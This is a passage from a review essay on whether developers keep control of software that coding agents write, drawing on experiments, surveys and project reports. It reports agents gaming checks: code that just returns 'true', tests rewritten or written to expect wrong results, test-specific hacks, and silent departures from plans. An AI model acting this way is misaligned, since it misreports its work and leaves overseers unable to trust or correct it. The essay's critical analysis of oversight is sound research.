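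Alakmeh and colleagues also asked participants to add a login feature as a second task, and neither group could use AI or the web. Only three of the 21 participants finished, one from the AI group and two from the other, which is too few to compare the groups.

In both studies, the person who changed the code had produced the first version shortly before. Real maintenance often falls to someone else, months later, who has no memory of the code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The quality of the code then matters more than how its first author worked. Qiao and colleagues cite a study of projects that adopted an AI coding tool, in which the gains in speed lasted two months but the increase in the code's complexity persisted.

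### Can knowing the architecture replace knowing the code?

Many defenders of delegation would accept everything above but argue that the owner needs to know only the architecture. Alakmeh and colleagues' study is the most relevant to this claim because participants had to draw the architecture as well as change the code.

The researchers sorted participants into three types. Ten people generally understood the system and could plan a change, but depended on AI to carry it out. They averaged 0.76 for comprehension, and most drew the architecture correctly, yet only three finished the registration task. Some got stuck on details of the database library, or on code that has to wait for a reply. Eight others let the AI lead or were lost without it. They averaged only 0.36 and most drew the architecture incorrectly, but four of the five who had ChatGPT finished. The remaining three did well at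 everything. The researchers used comprehension scores and task results to define these types, so the differences between them partly result from the definitions. Still, the study shows that a person can change a system successfully with AI without knowing its architecture, and that knowing the architecture is not always enough to make a change.

The first of these findings is less worrying for the payments owner than it looks, because an agent deals with the database library and she would need to do so herself only if the agent failed. The second should concern her more, because she can't assume that directing an agent through successful changes will teach her the architecture. If her control depends on knowing it, she has to study it deliberately.

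Knowing a system's architecture may not be enough to predict how changes to its code will affect it. One student in Qiao and colleagues' study passed nine of the 13 tests, and described using knowledge of the larger picture while the AI handled the smaller tasks. The same student scored zero out of four on questions about what would happen if someone removed a piece of the existing code. Across the group, participants whose test results improved most with Copilot tended to get worse at such questions, but the pattern was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

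Knowing the architecture would help the owner find much of the cause of the duplicate refunds. She would know that the checkout page, the payments service and the card-network client can each repeat a request, and she could check the records at each boundary to see where the second refund first appears. If it starts inside the payments service, she has to find out whether the code checks for an earlier refund and issues the new one in a single step, which a component diagram would not show. An agent could tell her, but she would need a way to check its answer.

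### The experiment that would test the assumption directly

The most direct test of whether people can keep control by working on specifications would have one group review specifications and another review code, then count the faults each group caught. None of these experiments did this. The TiCoder study described earlier comes fairly close, since developers judged short pieces of AI-written code much more accurately when they could also accept or reject concrete examples. Siu and colleagues counted how often people approved faulty specifications, but had no group that read code.

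A fair version would give specification reviewers and code reviewers the same system and the same amount of time, with several kinds of planted fault. Some faults would break a written requirement, some would come from a wrong requirement, and others would break something that users need but nobody wrote down. Specification reviewers would probably catch more of the wrong requirements. Code reviewers might notice that the service no longer records why charges fail, even if no document mentions those records. A third group could review both, to show how much reading the code adds once the specification is good.

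The existing experiments differ from the owner's situation in other ways. Most participants were students, the work lasted a few hours at most, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. Participants worked from requirements that researchers had written. The owner could ask a second agent to look for the fault, but the tests of understanding usually took the AI away, so they measure what she could do if her agents failed or she had reason to doubt them. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) observed ten experienced developers using a Copilot agent on unfamiliar code. One of them passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and a manager could not have learned this from the test results.

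## Observations and surveys of developers who supervise agents

Many developers say they leave the code to agents but keep control of the design. Researchers have watched a few dozen developers at work and surveyed several hundred more. Because these developers were mostly working on their own projects, the studies show everyday practice better than the experiments do. The studies did not measure how good the resulting software was.

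### Reading the code as well as planning it

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers use agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. To "vibe" is to accept what an agent produces without reading it. The survey had no question about whether developers kept control of the design, but 50 of the 99 volunteered that they directed the requirements and architecture.

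The 13 observed developers kept control of the plan. Of the 11 who were building something new, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised an agent's draft, and one had an agent polish a human plan. But they also oversaw the implementation. Nine of the 13 reviewed every change the agent made, and four of those nine made corrections by hand. The developers also gave the agent only a few steps at a time. The median for the whole group was 1.8 steps per prompt, and even the two developers with plans of about 70 steps never let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

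Much of the control that Huang and colleagues observed came from reading code and from frequent stops. The payments owner does neither, so this study supports her way of working less strongly than its title suggests.

Three developers came closer to her position, all on unfamiliar tasks. One was building a login system, one was improving a tutorial, and one was debugging the screen of an object-detection tool. They stated their requirements, did not necessarily read the code, and judged the result by running the program. They still paid close attention. Two refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and the third used a debugger to deal with misbehaving code. A tutorial's owner can check nearly everything she cares about by running it, but running a login system does not reveal how it stores passwords.

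The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the architecture.

Huang and colleagues describe all nine careful readers as working within their expertise, which makes it hard to separate the benefit of reading the code from the benefit of knowing the field. In the survey, 65 of the 99 respondents cited their existing expertise as critical to using agents well. The respondents were probably more enthusiastic about agents than most developers, because the researchers recruited them through AI-related projects on GitHub and only 6% of the people contacted replied. A 45-minute session also can't show whether a developer still controls the software six months later.

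### Who decides the design

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, compared practice in 2025 and 2026. For 2025 they analysed the writing of four well-known early adopters: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. All four kept decisions about architecture, technology and component boundaries for themselves, though their agents could suggest alternatives or draft a specification.

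These developers disagreed about how much of the code to read. Ronacher reviewed every line, and Hashimoto removed an agent's fix if he could not understand it. Steinberger said he no longer read most of the code, and that knowing the components and the overall design was usually enough. He is the clearest case here of a developer who controls the architecture but not the code, though he still watched the code as the agent wrote it and looked at key parts.

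One of Ronacher's examples shows what this approach can miss. He asked an agent for a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a caller may make. The result worked, but the agent had made poor choices about storage and left out jitter, the small random delays that stop many callers from retrying at the same moment. Ronacher thought someone who knows rate limiters could fix this easily, but that it was dangerous for anyone who doesn't. The payments service could pass every acceptance test and still have a similar fault.

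For their 2026 survey, Ververs and colleagues questioned 242 people in August and September, 171 of whom used coding agents at least monthly. They did not ask who should decide the architecture. The table shows how the agent users answered the most closely related questions and three questions about checking the work.

| Who should do this? | Mainly or only the human | About equally | Mainly or only the agent |
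|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Decide when and why to refactor | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Develop and criticise the ideas in a specification or plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Split work into chunks a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Review a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Judge that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |

Most respondents still want to set the goal and make the final decision, but agents now have a large part in the steps between. Nearly half would give the agent at least an equal share in working out the plan. Splitting up the work for review, which Ververs and colleagues classed as a human task in 2025, has become a shared one.

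They interpret such differences as a change over the year, which is plausible because agents became noticeably more reliable in November 2025. However, they compare four expert bloggers with a broad group of volunteers, most of them in Germany, so part of the difference may come from who took part. The survey also asked who should do each task, not who does it.

Another question is closer to the payments owner's choice. Ververs and colleagues described two ways of working. In one, the developer and agent divide the work through clear interfaces and hand-offs that the developer can inspect, which leaves her free while the agent works. In the other, they work together throughout, which takes her continuous attention but gives her a good grasp of the result. Working together was favoured by 34% of agent users for a familiar change that was easy to check, and by 78% for an unfamiliar part of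 the system, where the requirements might be subtle and mistakes would not be obvious. Even regular users of agents mostly prefer a clean division only where they could easily spot mistakes.

Ninety per cent of agent users also agreed that developers should be as accountable for an agent's faulty code as for their own. Thirty-six per cent would leave review mainly or entirely to the agent, so some users must hold both views. One respondent, who found reading the agent's code boring and repetitive, described reaching the point "where I just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

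### How much freedom developers give agents

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 agent users about their recent practice. Respondents rated how independently their agents worked on 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). About half gave a 4 or 5 for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), but only 34% did for planning.

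Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%. Osmani advised matching the amount of review to the damage a fault could do, but there is little sign that these developers did so. The 65 who worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm were, if anything, more relaxed than the rest about approving what an agent was about to do.

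After handing over a task, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They could select several reasons for doing so:

- The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%).
- It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%).
- It changed more than the developer had asked for (51%).
- It was about to change files it should not touch (35%).
- It was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

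The most common reasons concern intent. These developers directed the work while it was under way. An owner who writes a specification and comes back when the tests pass gives up the chance to do this. She could recover some of it by telling the agent to stop and ask when an instruction is ambiguous, as 57% of respondents wanted agents to do.

Wu and colleagues also distinguished reviewing the code an agent has written from reviewing an action before the agent takes it, such as running a command, reading a file of passwords or connecting to an outside service. Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not significant. Some of these approvals were surely reasonable, because many actions are routine.

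An agent's actions may leave no trace in the code. If the agent deletes records from the live database while fixing refunds, the finished refund code can still be correct and pass all the payments owner's tests. She would need a record of the agent's actions to discover the deletion, but only 20% of respondents logged or audited agent actions.

These findings all depend on people describing their own habits accurately. As a reason for caution, Huang and colleagues cite a trial by Joel Becker and others in which 16 experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Records of behaviour are better evidence. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users were more likely than others to let the agent act without asking for approval, but also interrupted it more often. Some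 developers may therefore be replacing advance approval with monitoring, which provides oversight only while they are paying attention.

### From five stages of supervision to seven

Sheridan's theory of supervisory control divides the work of supervising an automatic system, such as an autopilot or an industrial robot, into five stages. The supervisor plans what the system should do, teaches it by turning the plan into commands, monitors it as it runs, intervenes when it goes wrong, and learns from what happened. If the commands need changing after an intervention, the supervisor returns to teaching. What the supervisor learns informs the next plan.

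*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this fits coding agents. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise agents. From these they derived seven stages.

| Sheridan's stage | What developers did with coding agents |
|---|---|
| Plan | Plan: write a plan that also serves as the agent's first instruction |
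| Teach | Teach: prompt the agent again to correct its work |
| Monitor | Monitor the agent, wait while doing something else, then review the finished work |
| Intervene | Teach again, or fix the code by hand |
| Learn | Update assets: write lessons into files that the agent will use next time |

The new waiting stage fits Bainbridge's point that people can't watch a quiet display for long. Some participants used the time to supervise another agent, and one watched YouTube. But the less they monitored, the more they depended on the final review. One participant explained that a plan cannot include all of his intent, so the agent guesses the rest, and he finds the wrong guesses only at review.

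The change to the last stage matters more for understanding. In Sheridan's version the supervisor learns, whereas in the new version she records a lesson in an instruction file or project notes. This helps the agent next time, but a team can build up excellent instructions for its agents while its members know no more than before.

Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's five stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew. The sessions were also too short to include maintenance months later.

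### More planning, and agents that supervise agents

Park and colleagues analysed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, with nearly 13,000 comments, to see how supervision works outside a study session. Many of the developers put most of their effort into the plan so that less could go wrong later. Some had the agent interview them until it had no more questions. Others asked two models to write competing plans and then merge the better ideas. They listed what the agent must not do as well as what it should. One wrote a "change contract" that named the expected behaviour, the files the agent could modify and what it must not touch. The list of modifiable files is much like the list of changeable objects in Liskov and Wing's specifications.

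Some posters reported that good plans let agents run for days without interruption or finish in a single pass. One also said that planning gave them a very clear understanding of the features and architecture before any code existed. This is good evidence that people can learn something from writing a specification. The experiments with ready-made requirements could not show this.

Developers also handed much of the supervision to other agents. One agent checked whether another was stuck. A reviewing agent sent faults back to the agent that wrote the code, and they repeated this until the reviewer reported no more faults. Some developers used models from different companies as reviewers, because each model misses different faults, or ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. Others used hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points, such as running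 the relevant test after every edit.

A person can stay involved in such a system. For example, one developer's message relay between Claude and Codex froze and raised an alert whenever something odd happened. By the time many of these developers looked at a change, agents had already removed the obvious mistakes. This saves time, but the developer mainly sees what those agents missed or chose to report. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her knowledge of the code now depends on a second set of agents, and she needs a way to check them too. She could plant a few known faults and count how many the reviewers find.

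A few developers kept some work for themselves on purpose. One periodically rewrote a risky function or database migration without the agent "just to keep the map in my head". This is close to the deliberate practice that Bainbridge's argument supports.

These posts show what enthusiasts do and believe, since 96 of the 102 discussions came from forums devoted to Claude Code or Codex. Park and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether more planning reduces later corrections and whether delegated review improves the code.

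### When review becomes the bottleneck

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. All of them build agents for software work, and most of the interviewees used agents to do so, which probably puts them ahead of ordinary teams. As code became easier to produce, their effort shifted to other work. Requirements, coordination and deployment, which had always taken time, now stood out more, and reviewing generated code and evaluating how agents behave became new and increasingly central tasks.

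Wu and colleagues found the same pressure in a broader group. Sixty-nine per cent of their respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

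Practitioners increasingly call the result cognitive debt, the gap between what people understand about a system and what they need to understand to work on it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources on cognitive debt, mostly articles by practitioners, published between February 2025 and September 2026. By this definition, the debt arises when nobody available knows a part of the system. A developer who does not know that part is not necessarily in debt, because a colleague may know it, but the payments owner has no such colleague.

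The accounts agree that this debt is hard to see while the code works, the tests pass and the team ships features. It becomes apparent when someone has to change the code or explain a failure. One source contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Others describe engineers who avoid parts of the code they no longer trust, and newcomers who learn slowly because no colleague can explain why the code is the way it is. The writers blame the speed of code generation, deadlines and shallower reviews. They add that an agent's reasons for a choice can be lost when its session ends.

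Developers have always copied code and used libraries they did not understand, and one source calls cognitive debt a human problem that AI amplifies. That seems right, but scale still matters when the remedy is for someone to read the code, because more code takes longer to read.

These accounts are consistent with the losses of understanding that some experiments measured. They can't show how common the problem is, because people who have lost track of their code are more likely to write about it than people who haven't. The number of sources also peaked in March 2026, a month after a widely read post by Margaret-Anne Storey, a researcher and co-author of the review, so some writers may have fitted their experience to a new term. Tavantzis and colleagues excluded sources that only restated her position, and chose not to report how often each theme appeared.

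### Remedies that still need testing

The most common advice is to keep changes small. One practitioner never generates more code than a person can review in one sitting, and others split work into pieces that a team can understand and undo separately. A second remedy is a comprehension gate, which blocks a change until somebody can explain it. In one version, the agent quizzes the developer about the new code and blocks the commit until the answers are good enough. Teams can also record why they made each decision, rotate who looks after each component, or hold a quarterly audit in which two engineers try to explain every file that changes often. According to one source, payments are among the areas that most need a human owner.

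Tavantzis and colleagues collected recommendations and experience, not trials that compare teams with and without a remedy. The nearest experimental support is for the tool Ivie, whose short explanations beside new code were associated with much better answers to comprehension questions. That is encouraging for explanations, but it is not direct evidence for a gate that requires developers to pass a quiz. A developer under deadline pressure may learn to pass the quiz without learning the system, and an agent that misunderstands its own code will mark wrong answers as right.

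Small changes and comprehension gates also give up some of the effort delegation was meant to save, because someone has to read the code. The payments owner could try a less laborious gate that uses only the interface. Before each release, she would write down what the service should do in a few awkward cases, such as a refund that arrives while the original charge is still pending, and then run those cases. A wrong prediction would reveal either a fault in the service or a gap in her understanding, but not how to repair the code.

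Lyu and colleagues describe an alternative called regenerative software, which some practitioners are starting to consider. The team stops trying to understand every version of the code and instead preserves the specifications, tests and infrastructure it would need to rebuild and check the software on demand. This applies the spec-as-source idea to maintenance, and it is attractive for a component that is small, well specified and easy to replace. But Lyu and colleagues also report two difficulties from the same interviews. Tests can become the standard of correctness merely because they exist, whether or not they capture what anyone wants. And a provider's model update can change how an agent plans and behaves even though the team has changed nothing.

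## Reports from projects in which agents write nearly all the code

Several teams have published accounts of working roughly as the payments owner does, on much larger programs. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that grew to about a million lines in five months, all written by Codex, the company's coding agent. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 weeks in which a software engineering professor on the research team used Claude to build a tool that makes slides and documents accessible to people with disabilities. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* recounts how a maintainer replaced the scripting engine of a nine-year-old monitoring system.

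Two other projects reproduced existing software. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports an experiment at Anthropic. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, made vinext, its own version of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. The table also includes StrongDM.

| Project | What people decided | Who wrote the checks | What people did while agents worked |
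|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal product | Tasks, acceptance criteria, architecture | The agent | Wrote prompts, reviewed changes if they chose to |
| StrongDM's security software | Specifications and scenarios | People chose scenarios, AI judged results | Watched the scores, read no code |
| Accessibility tool | Goals, acceptance criteria, architecture | The agent, to the engineer's design | Studied failures, read almost no code |
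| SkyWalking | The plan and what had to stay identical | The agent, to the maintainer's design, plus existing tests | Read plans, interrupted the agent, reviewed how the code worked |
| C compiler | The goal and a few design choices | Carlini, plus existing test suites | Improved the tests |
| vinext | Architecture and order of work | The agent, plus tests from the original framework | Corrected wrong turns |

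### Keeping the parts separate

Lopopolo's team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged about 1,500 changes and wrote no code by hand. To keep the program orderly, they divided each business area into six layers, from data types to the user interface. Code may depend on other layers in one direction only, and anything that every area needs, such as login, comes in through a single interface. Linters, which check code without running it, reject changes that break these rules, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. Within a layer, the agent has a lot of freedom. For instance, it must check the format of incoming data but can choose how.

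This is close to what Parnas recommended, and the linters apply the rules to every change, however fast changes arrive. But Codex also wrote the linters, and a faulty one could pass builds that contain forbidden dependencies, much as IronFleet's build tool approved programs after its prover had crashed. People can test for this without reading the linter. Six layers make 15 backward dependencies possible, so an engineer could introduce each one separately and confirm that the build fails. Lopopolo does not say whether anyone ran such a test.

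Dependency rules also cover only part of what makes an architecture good. For example, two poorly written copies of the same function can both sit in the correct layer. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the codebase, including poor ones, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. When this was no longer enough, the team wrote down some "golden principles", such as preferring shared functions to new ones, and had agents look for violations and propose small repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. However, the principles cover only problems that somebody has already recognised, and Lopopolo says the team does not know how coherent such a system will remain over years.

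Human review was optional, and agents did most of the reviewing. Few checks could block a change, because Lopopolo thinks that when agents work this fast, waiting wastes more time than correcting mistakes. Like Jain's advice to ship fast and revert faster, this approach suits an internal product better than a payments service. By April 2026, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* was describing the project as having no human review.

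In June, Tessl's *Harness Engineering* reported that a teammate had replaced one of the codebase's connections with a different program while Lopopolo was using it, and hadn't told him. The change did not interrupt his work, but he found the discovery "shocking". In one sense this was a success, because a good interface is supposed to hide such changes from its users. The incident also shows that an engineer's knowledge of a system can go out of date without any test failing.

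The engineer in Davis and colleagues' study first enforced his architecture by having agents audit the code to check that components stayed within their boundaries. But the codebase outgrew what one agent could read at once. The audits were expensive and inconsistent, and the structure drifted. He then created a machine-readable catalogue that lists each component's files, its type of boundary and the checks that apply to it. Deterministic programs that read this catalogue replaced the auditing agents, one area at a time. For rules this definite, such programs seem clearly better than an AI reviewer.

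### Checks that the agent can't rewrite

StrongDM's agents soon learned to pass narrow tests with code that just returned "true". McCarthy adds that an agent can also rewrite a test stored in the codebase to match the code. At SkyWalking, Claude made wrong assumptions and then wrote tests that expected the wrong results. Every test passed, and the maintainer discovered the errors only by having Codex review the tests.

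StrongDM therefore replaced tests with scenarios, which describe from start to finish how a user would get something done. The team often keeps these outside the codebase, for the same reason that researchers hold tests back from agents. StrongDM's software manages who can use which services, so a scenario might follow a new employee who needs access to a shared document. An AI model judges whether each simulated attempt would satisfy the user, and the team calculates

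satisfaction = attempts that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all attempts observed

McCarthy prefers this score to pass or fail because much of the software itself contains AI and does not behave the same way every time. But the score does not reflect how bad a failure is. If the payments owner simulated 1,000 purchases and 990 went well, the software would score 99% whether the other ten customers saw a confusing message or were charged twice. She could use the satisfaction score for matters of degree, such as whether error messages are helpful, and keep an absolute rule against double charging.

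StrongDM's agents built imitations of six outside services, including Slack and the login service Okta, because the live services limit how many requests they accept. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations, and can simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that the agents worked largely from the services' public documentation.

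Stanford Law School objects that this testing is circular. AI wrote the product, built the imitations used to test it and judged the results, so a single misunderstanding could affect all three. If the agents misread how Okta withdraws a user's access, for example, the product and the imitation of Okta could share the error. The tests could then pass even though a dismissed employee could still open files.

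Willison quotes Jay Taylor, who created StrongDM's imitations of the services, as saying the goal was full compatibility with the most popular public software libraries for connecting to each service. Those libraries were made for the real services, so they provide an independent but partial check on the imitations. They probably test normal use better than the unusual requests an attacker might send, and those requests matter a great deal for security software. Running a sample of the scenarios on the real services and having people judge some of the results would test the method more directly. McCarthy's account describes a promising method but doesn't show how well it works, because it includes no satisfaction scores or fault counts.

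The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room to improve. Willison estimates that this comes to about $20,000 a month and says the approach is far less interesting at that price.

### Copying a program that already works

SkyWalking's users had built dashboards, alerts and scripts that depended on its outward behaviour. The maintainer therefore required every configuration setting, metric name and piece of scripting syntax to stay byte-for-byte identical while agents rebuilt the engine underneath. The agents changed about 77,000 lines in five weeks. The maintainer estimated that this work would normally take a senior engineer five to eight months.

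The main check ran more than 1,290 expressions through both the old and new engines and required identical results. This is stronger than comparing the new engine with a written contract, because it can also detect changes to behaviour that nobody had promised. Users may depend on such behaviour (Hyrum's law), so the check gives them some protection, though only for the expressions tested.

These are nearly ideal conditions for control through an interface, yet the maintainer concluded that specifying inputs and outputs was not enough. Claude sometimes passed the specification tests with a hack that suited only the test case, or with code that did not fit the rest of the design and would have been impossible to extend. When it met an obstacle that conflicted with the plan, it improvised without mentioning the conflict. The maintainer regularly had to stop it, revise the plan and start again.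 An owner who expects agents to do all later maintenance might care less about the complaints that concern future contributors more than current users, but she would still care about the unmentioned departures from the plan.

Carlini had 16 Claude agents build a C compiler. The project took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback, because he found that the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the checks were nearly perfect. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter checks on each change.

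He also used GCC, an established C compiler, to locate faults. When the agents tried to compile the Linux operating-system kernel, his test program compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the agents could compile some of those files with GCC instead and repeat the test until they had narrowed down the fault.

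The finished compiler could build Linux and passed about 99% of the tests in most standard suites. Zhao and colleagues probably ran their held-out tests on this compiler, although they counted 186,000 lines. Soon after its release, someone tried it on random programs from two generators. Without reporting an error, it incorrectly compiled 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from the other.

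Regehr (2026), whose research group created both generators, then tested how wrong the compiler was. He reduced each failure to a few lines of C and asked Codex to fix the compiler, with no guidance beyond the reduced case and two good compilers for comparison. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 random programs from each generator produced no failures. If one in 67,000 such programs still failed, 200,000 in a row would pass only about 5% of the time.

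Regehr does not program in Rust, the language of the compiler, and did not try to understand the code. His experiment is the best evidence in these reports that a person can detect and correct faults without understanding the implementation. But he had an expert's knowledge of compilers, generators that had already found hundreds of faults elsewhere, and reference compilers to supply the right answers. When one of his reduced programs turned out to be invalid C and led Codex to make a badly wrong change, he noticed and discarded the change. The payments owner would have a comparable reference only if her service replaced an older one that she trusted.

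Lattner, who helped build the widely used compiler Clang, did read the code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he described a coherent textbook design, but also choices that seemed intended to pass tests rather than solve the general problem. He predicted that the compiler would not work well beyond its test suite. The results from Regehr's tools suggest that this was too pessimistic, at least for the kinds of valid program those tools generate. But Regehr's tests could not assess the design, and he said he did not know whether Codex's fixes were good in any sense beyond seeming to work.

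### Faults that passed the checks

Cloudflare's vinext also had an unusually good specification. The original framework, Next.js, has thorough documentation and thousands of tests, some of which the project reused. Faulkner, an engineering manager, planned the architecture with Claude in a couple of hours and then directed more than 800 agent sessions at a total cost of about $1,100. Agents reviewed the changes, which were merged if the tests passed. By its launch in February 2026, vinext had more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests. Cloudflare labelled vinext experimental but said a customer was already using it on a live site.

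Within days, *vinext* (2026), by the security company Hacktron, listed 24 security and quality problems that the company had confirmed by hand. In one of the worst, a visitor could receive data from another person's session if their requests overlapped. The tests had missed this because they sent one request at a time, the same gap as in the payments owner's test for duplicate charges.

Another problem arose because Cloudflare's agents did not copy a safety rule in Next.js. Next.js keeps responses to logged-in users out of the shared cache, which stores responses that anyone may receive. According to Hacktron, this rule grew out of problems in live use and was in neither the documentation nor the tests. The agents missed it because they copied the published interface. A mature program can contain many rules learned this way over years, and a new implementation will lack any that nobody wrote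 down.

Other companies found faults too. cubic, which sells AI code review, reported a way around login checks that none of the 1,700 tests had caught, and blamed this on choosing tests one feature at a time. The chief executive of Vercel, which makes Next.js, announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them critical, from his account @rauchg. All three companies had something to gain from finding faults in vinext. But Hacktron says the problems it reported were later fixed, so its findings are hard to dismiss as marketing. It also says first versions written by people are just as fragile, which makes vinext poor evidence that AI writes less secure code than people do.

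The feature tests checked that vinext did what a website builder would want. Hacktron's agents looked for ways to misuse it and produced 45 findings overnight. A person then removed false positives and minor issues, and Hacktron warns that its AI model's severity ratings are often wrong. The payments owner could delegate this search too, but she would need somebody who can tell which findings matter.

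In Davis and colleagues' project, users discovered a different kind of failure, in which some documents passed the standard accessibility checkers even though their meaning had changed. The engineer had treated passing these outside tools as evidence of accessibility, and he responded by building his own checks from the accessibility standard.

Reading the code also misses some faults. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) traces a failure to a database query that an AI had written to analyse how customers used a product. The query worked in a trial environment, then passed the automated checks and a thorough review. In live use, it combined far too many records and tied up the database's connections. Alerts went off, and the engineers on call undid recent releases while they looked for the cause, which they found in 28 minutes. Grafana Labs' AI investigator found it in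 eight, but the company published this comparison to promote that product. The incident supports the case for monitoring and quick reversal, because the fault depended on conditions that neither the tests nor the reviewers had reproduced.

### Turning failures into rules

The engineer in Davis and colleagues' study inspected almost none of the agents' code and supervised them mainly by studying what went wrong. He asked whether each failure was an isolated mistake or a sign of a missing rule or boundary. If a rule or boundary was missing, he either changed the architecture to make that kind of failure impossible or added a check to detect it. Later agents had to work within the new rule.

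Agents kept breaking conventions that nobody had told them about, then wasted time on repairs. He added a program that finds the rules that apply to the files an agent is about to edit and includes them in the agent's instructions. Of his 88 field notes, 35 were mainly about checks and 20 about architecture. By the end, the tests, checks, documentation and tools came to 1.16 million lines, compared with 420,000 lines of production code.

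This suggests that a specification fixed in advance may be incomplete. The engineer began with rules based on known requirements, including the accessibility standard, but Davis and colleagues call these "necessary but not sufficient". When he applied what he had learned to two smaller projects, they started faster, but new kinds of failure appeared in both. If his experience is typical, the payments owner should set aside time after launch to amend her specification.

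Agents make late changes much easier. The engineer had them convert a web interface of about 100,000 lines to a stricter programming language in two days, and the project's checks found no defects. A team that discovers a better design late can therefore often still adopt it. OpenAI's team similarly turns review comments and users' bug reports into documentation or linter rules.

The method does little about silent faults, such as missing records of failed charges, because it let through changes that produced no sign of failure. The checks can also be wrong, and the tests and code analyses alone are about one and a half times the size of the product.

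Someone must also recognise which failures point to a missing rule and have the authority to add it. One engineer in sole charge could do both, but in a large company the person who notices the pattern may be allowed to fix only the latest instance. Claude did not suggest such rules at first but began to as examples accumulated in the codebase, so agents may eventually take over some of this judgement.

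### How far to trust these accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents that their reports describe. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also notes that OpenAI's report contains a lot about keeping the code tidy but little about verifying that the product does the right thing. Lopopolo does describe agents that operate the product in a browser and record videos of a bug before and after the fix, but he gives no figures for how often faults reached users.

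The claims about speed are the weakest part of these reports. Lopopolo's estimate that the work took a tenth of the usual time and SkyWalking's figure of five to eight months both lack a comparison team. Teams whose experiments went badly are also less likely to publish. Admissions that make a project look worse, such as OpenAI's lost Fridays or SkyWalking's tests with wrong expected results, deserve more trust. Carlini, who used to look for security flaws professionally, wrote that programmers deploying software they have never verified is a real concern.

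Davis and colleagues took more care than the companies did. The engineer wrote his notes at the time, and the team could compare them with a record of 18,662 code changes. A second researcher independently classified ten of the incidents and mostly agreed with him. But the engineer led the analysis of his own work, and the study did not measure how many faults remained. He had 16 years of experience in software engineering, so a less experienced owner might not do as well. The work also caused him physical strain, and he used the tools obsessively and neglected personal relationships. This harm matters for oversight because the whole method depended on one person's judgement.

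The compiler and vinext provide the best evidence because their code is public and outsiders with different interests could test it. Those outsiders quickly found serious faults in both that the projects' own tests had missed. OpenAI's product is internal, so outsiders can't test it. StrongDM has released the code of one program, but published another only as a specification in three documents for readers to give to their own agents. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) reports that Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026, but the sale is little evidence of the quality of unreviewed code. OpenAI and StrongDM could publish how many faults reached users, how long each went unnoticed and how long each took to repair, without releasing any code.
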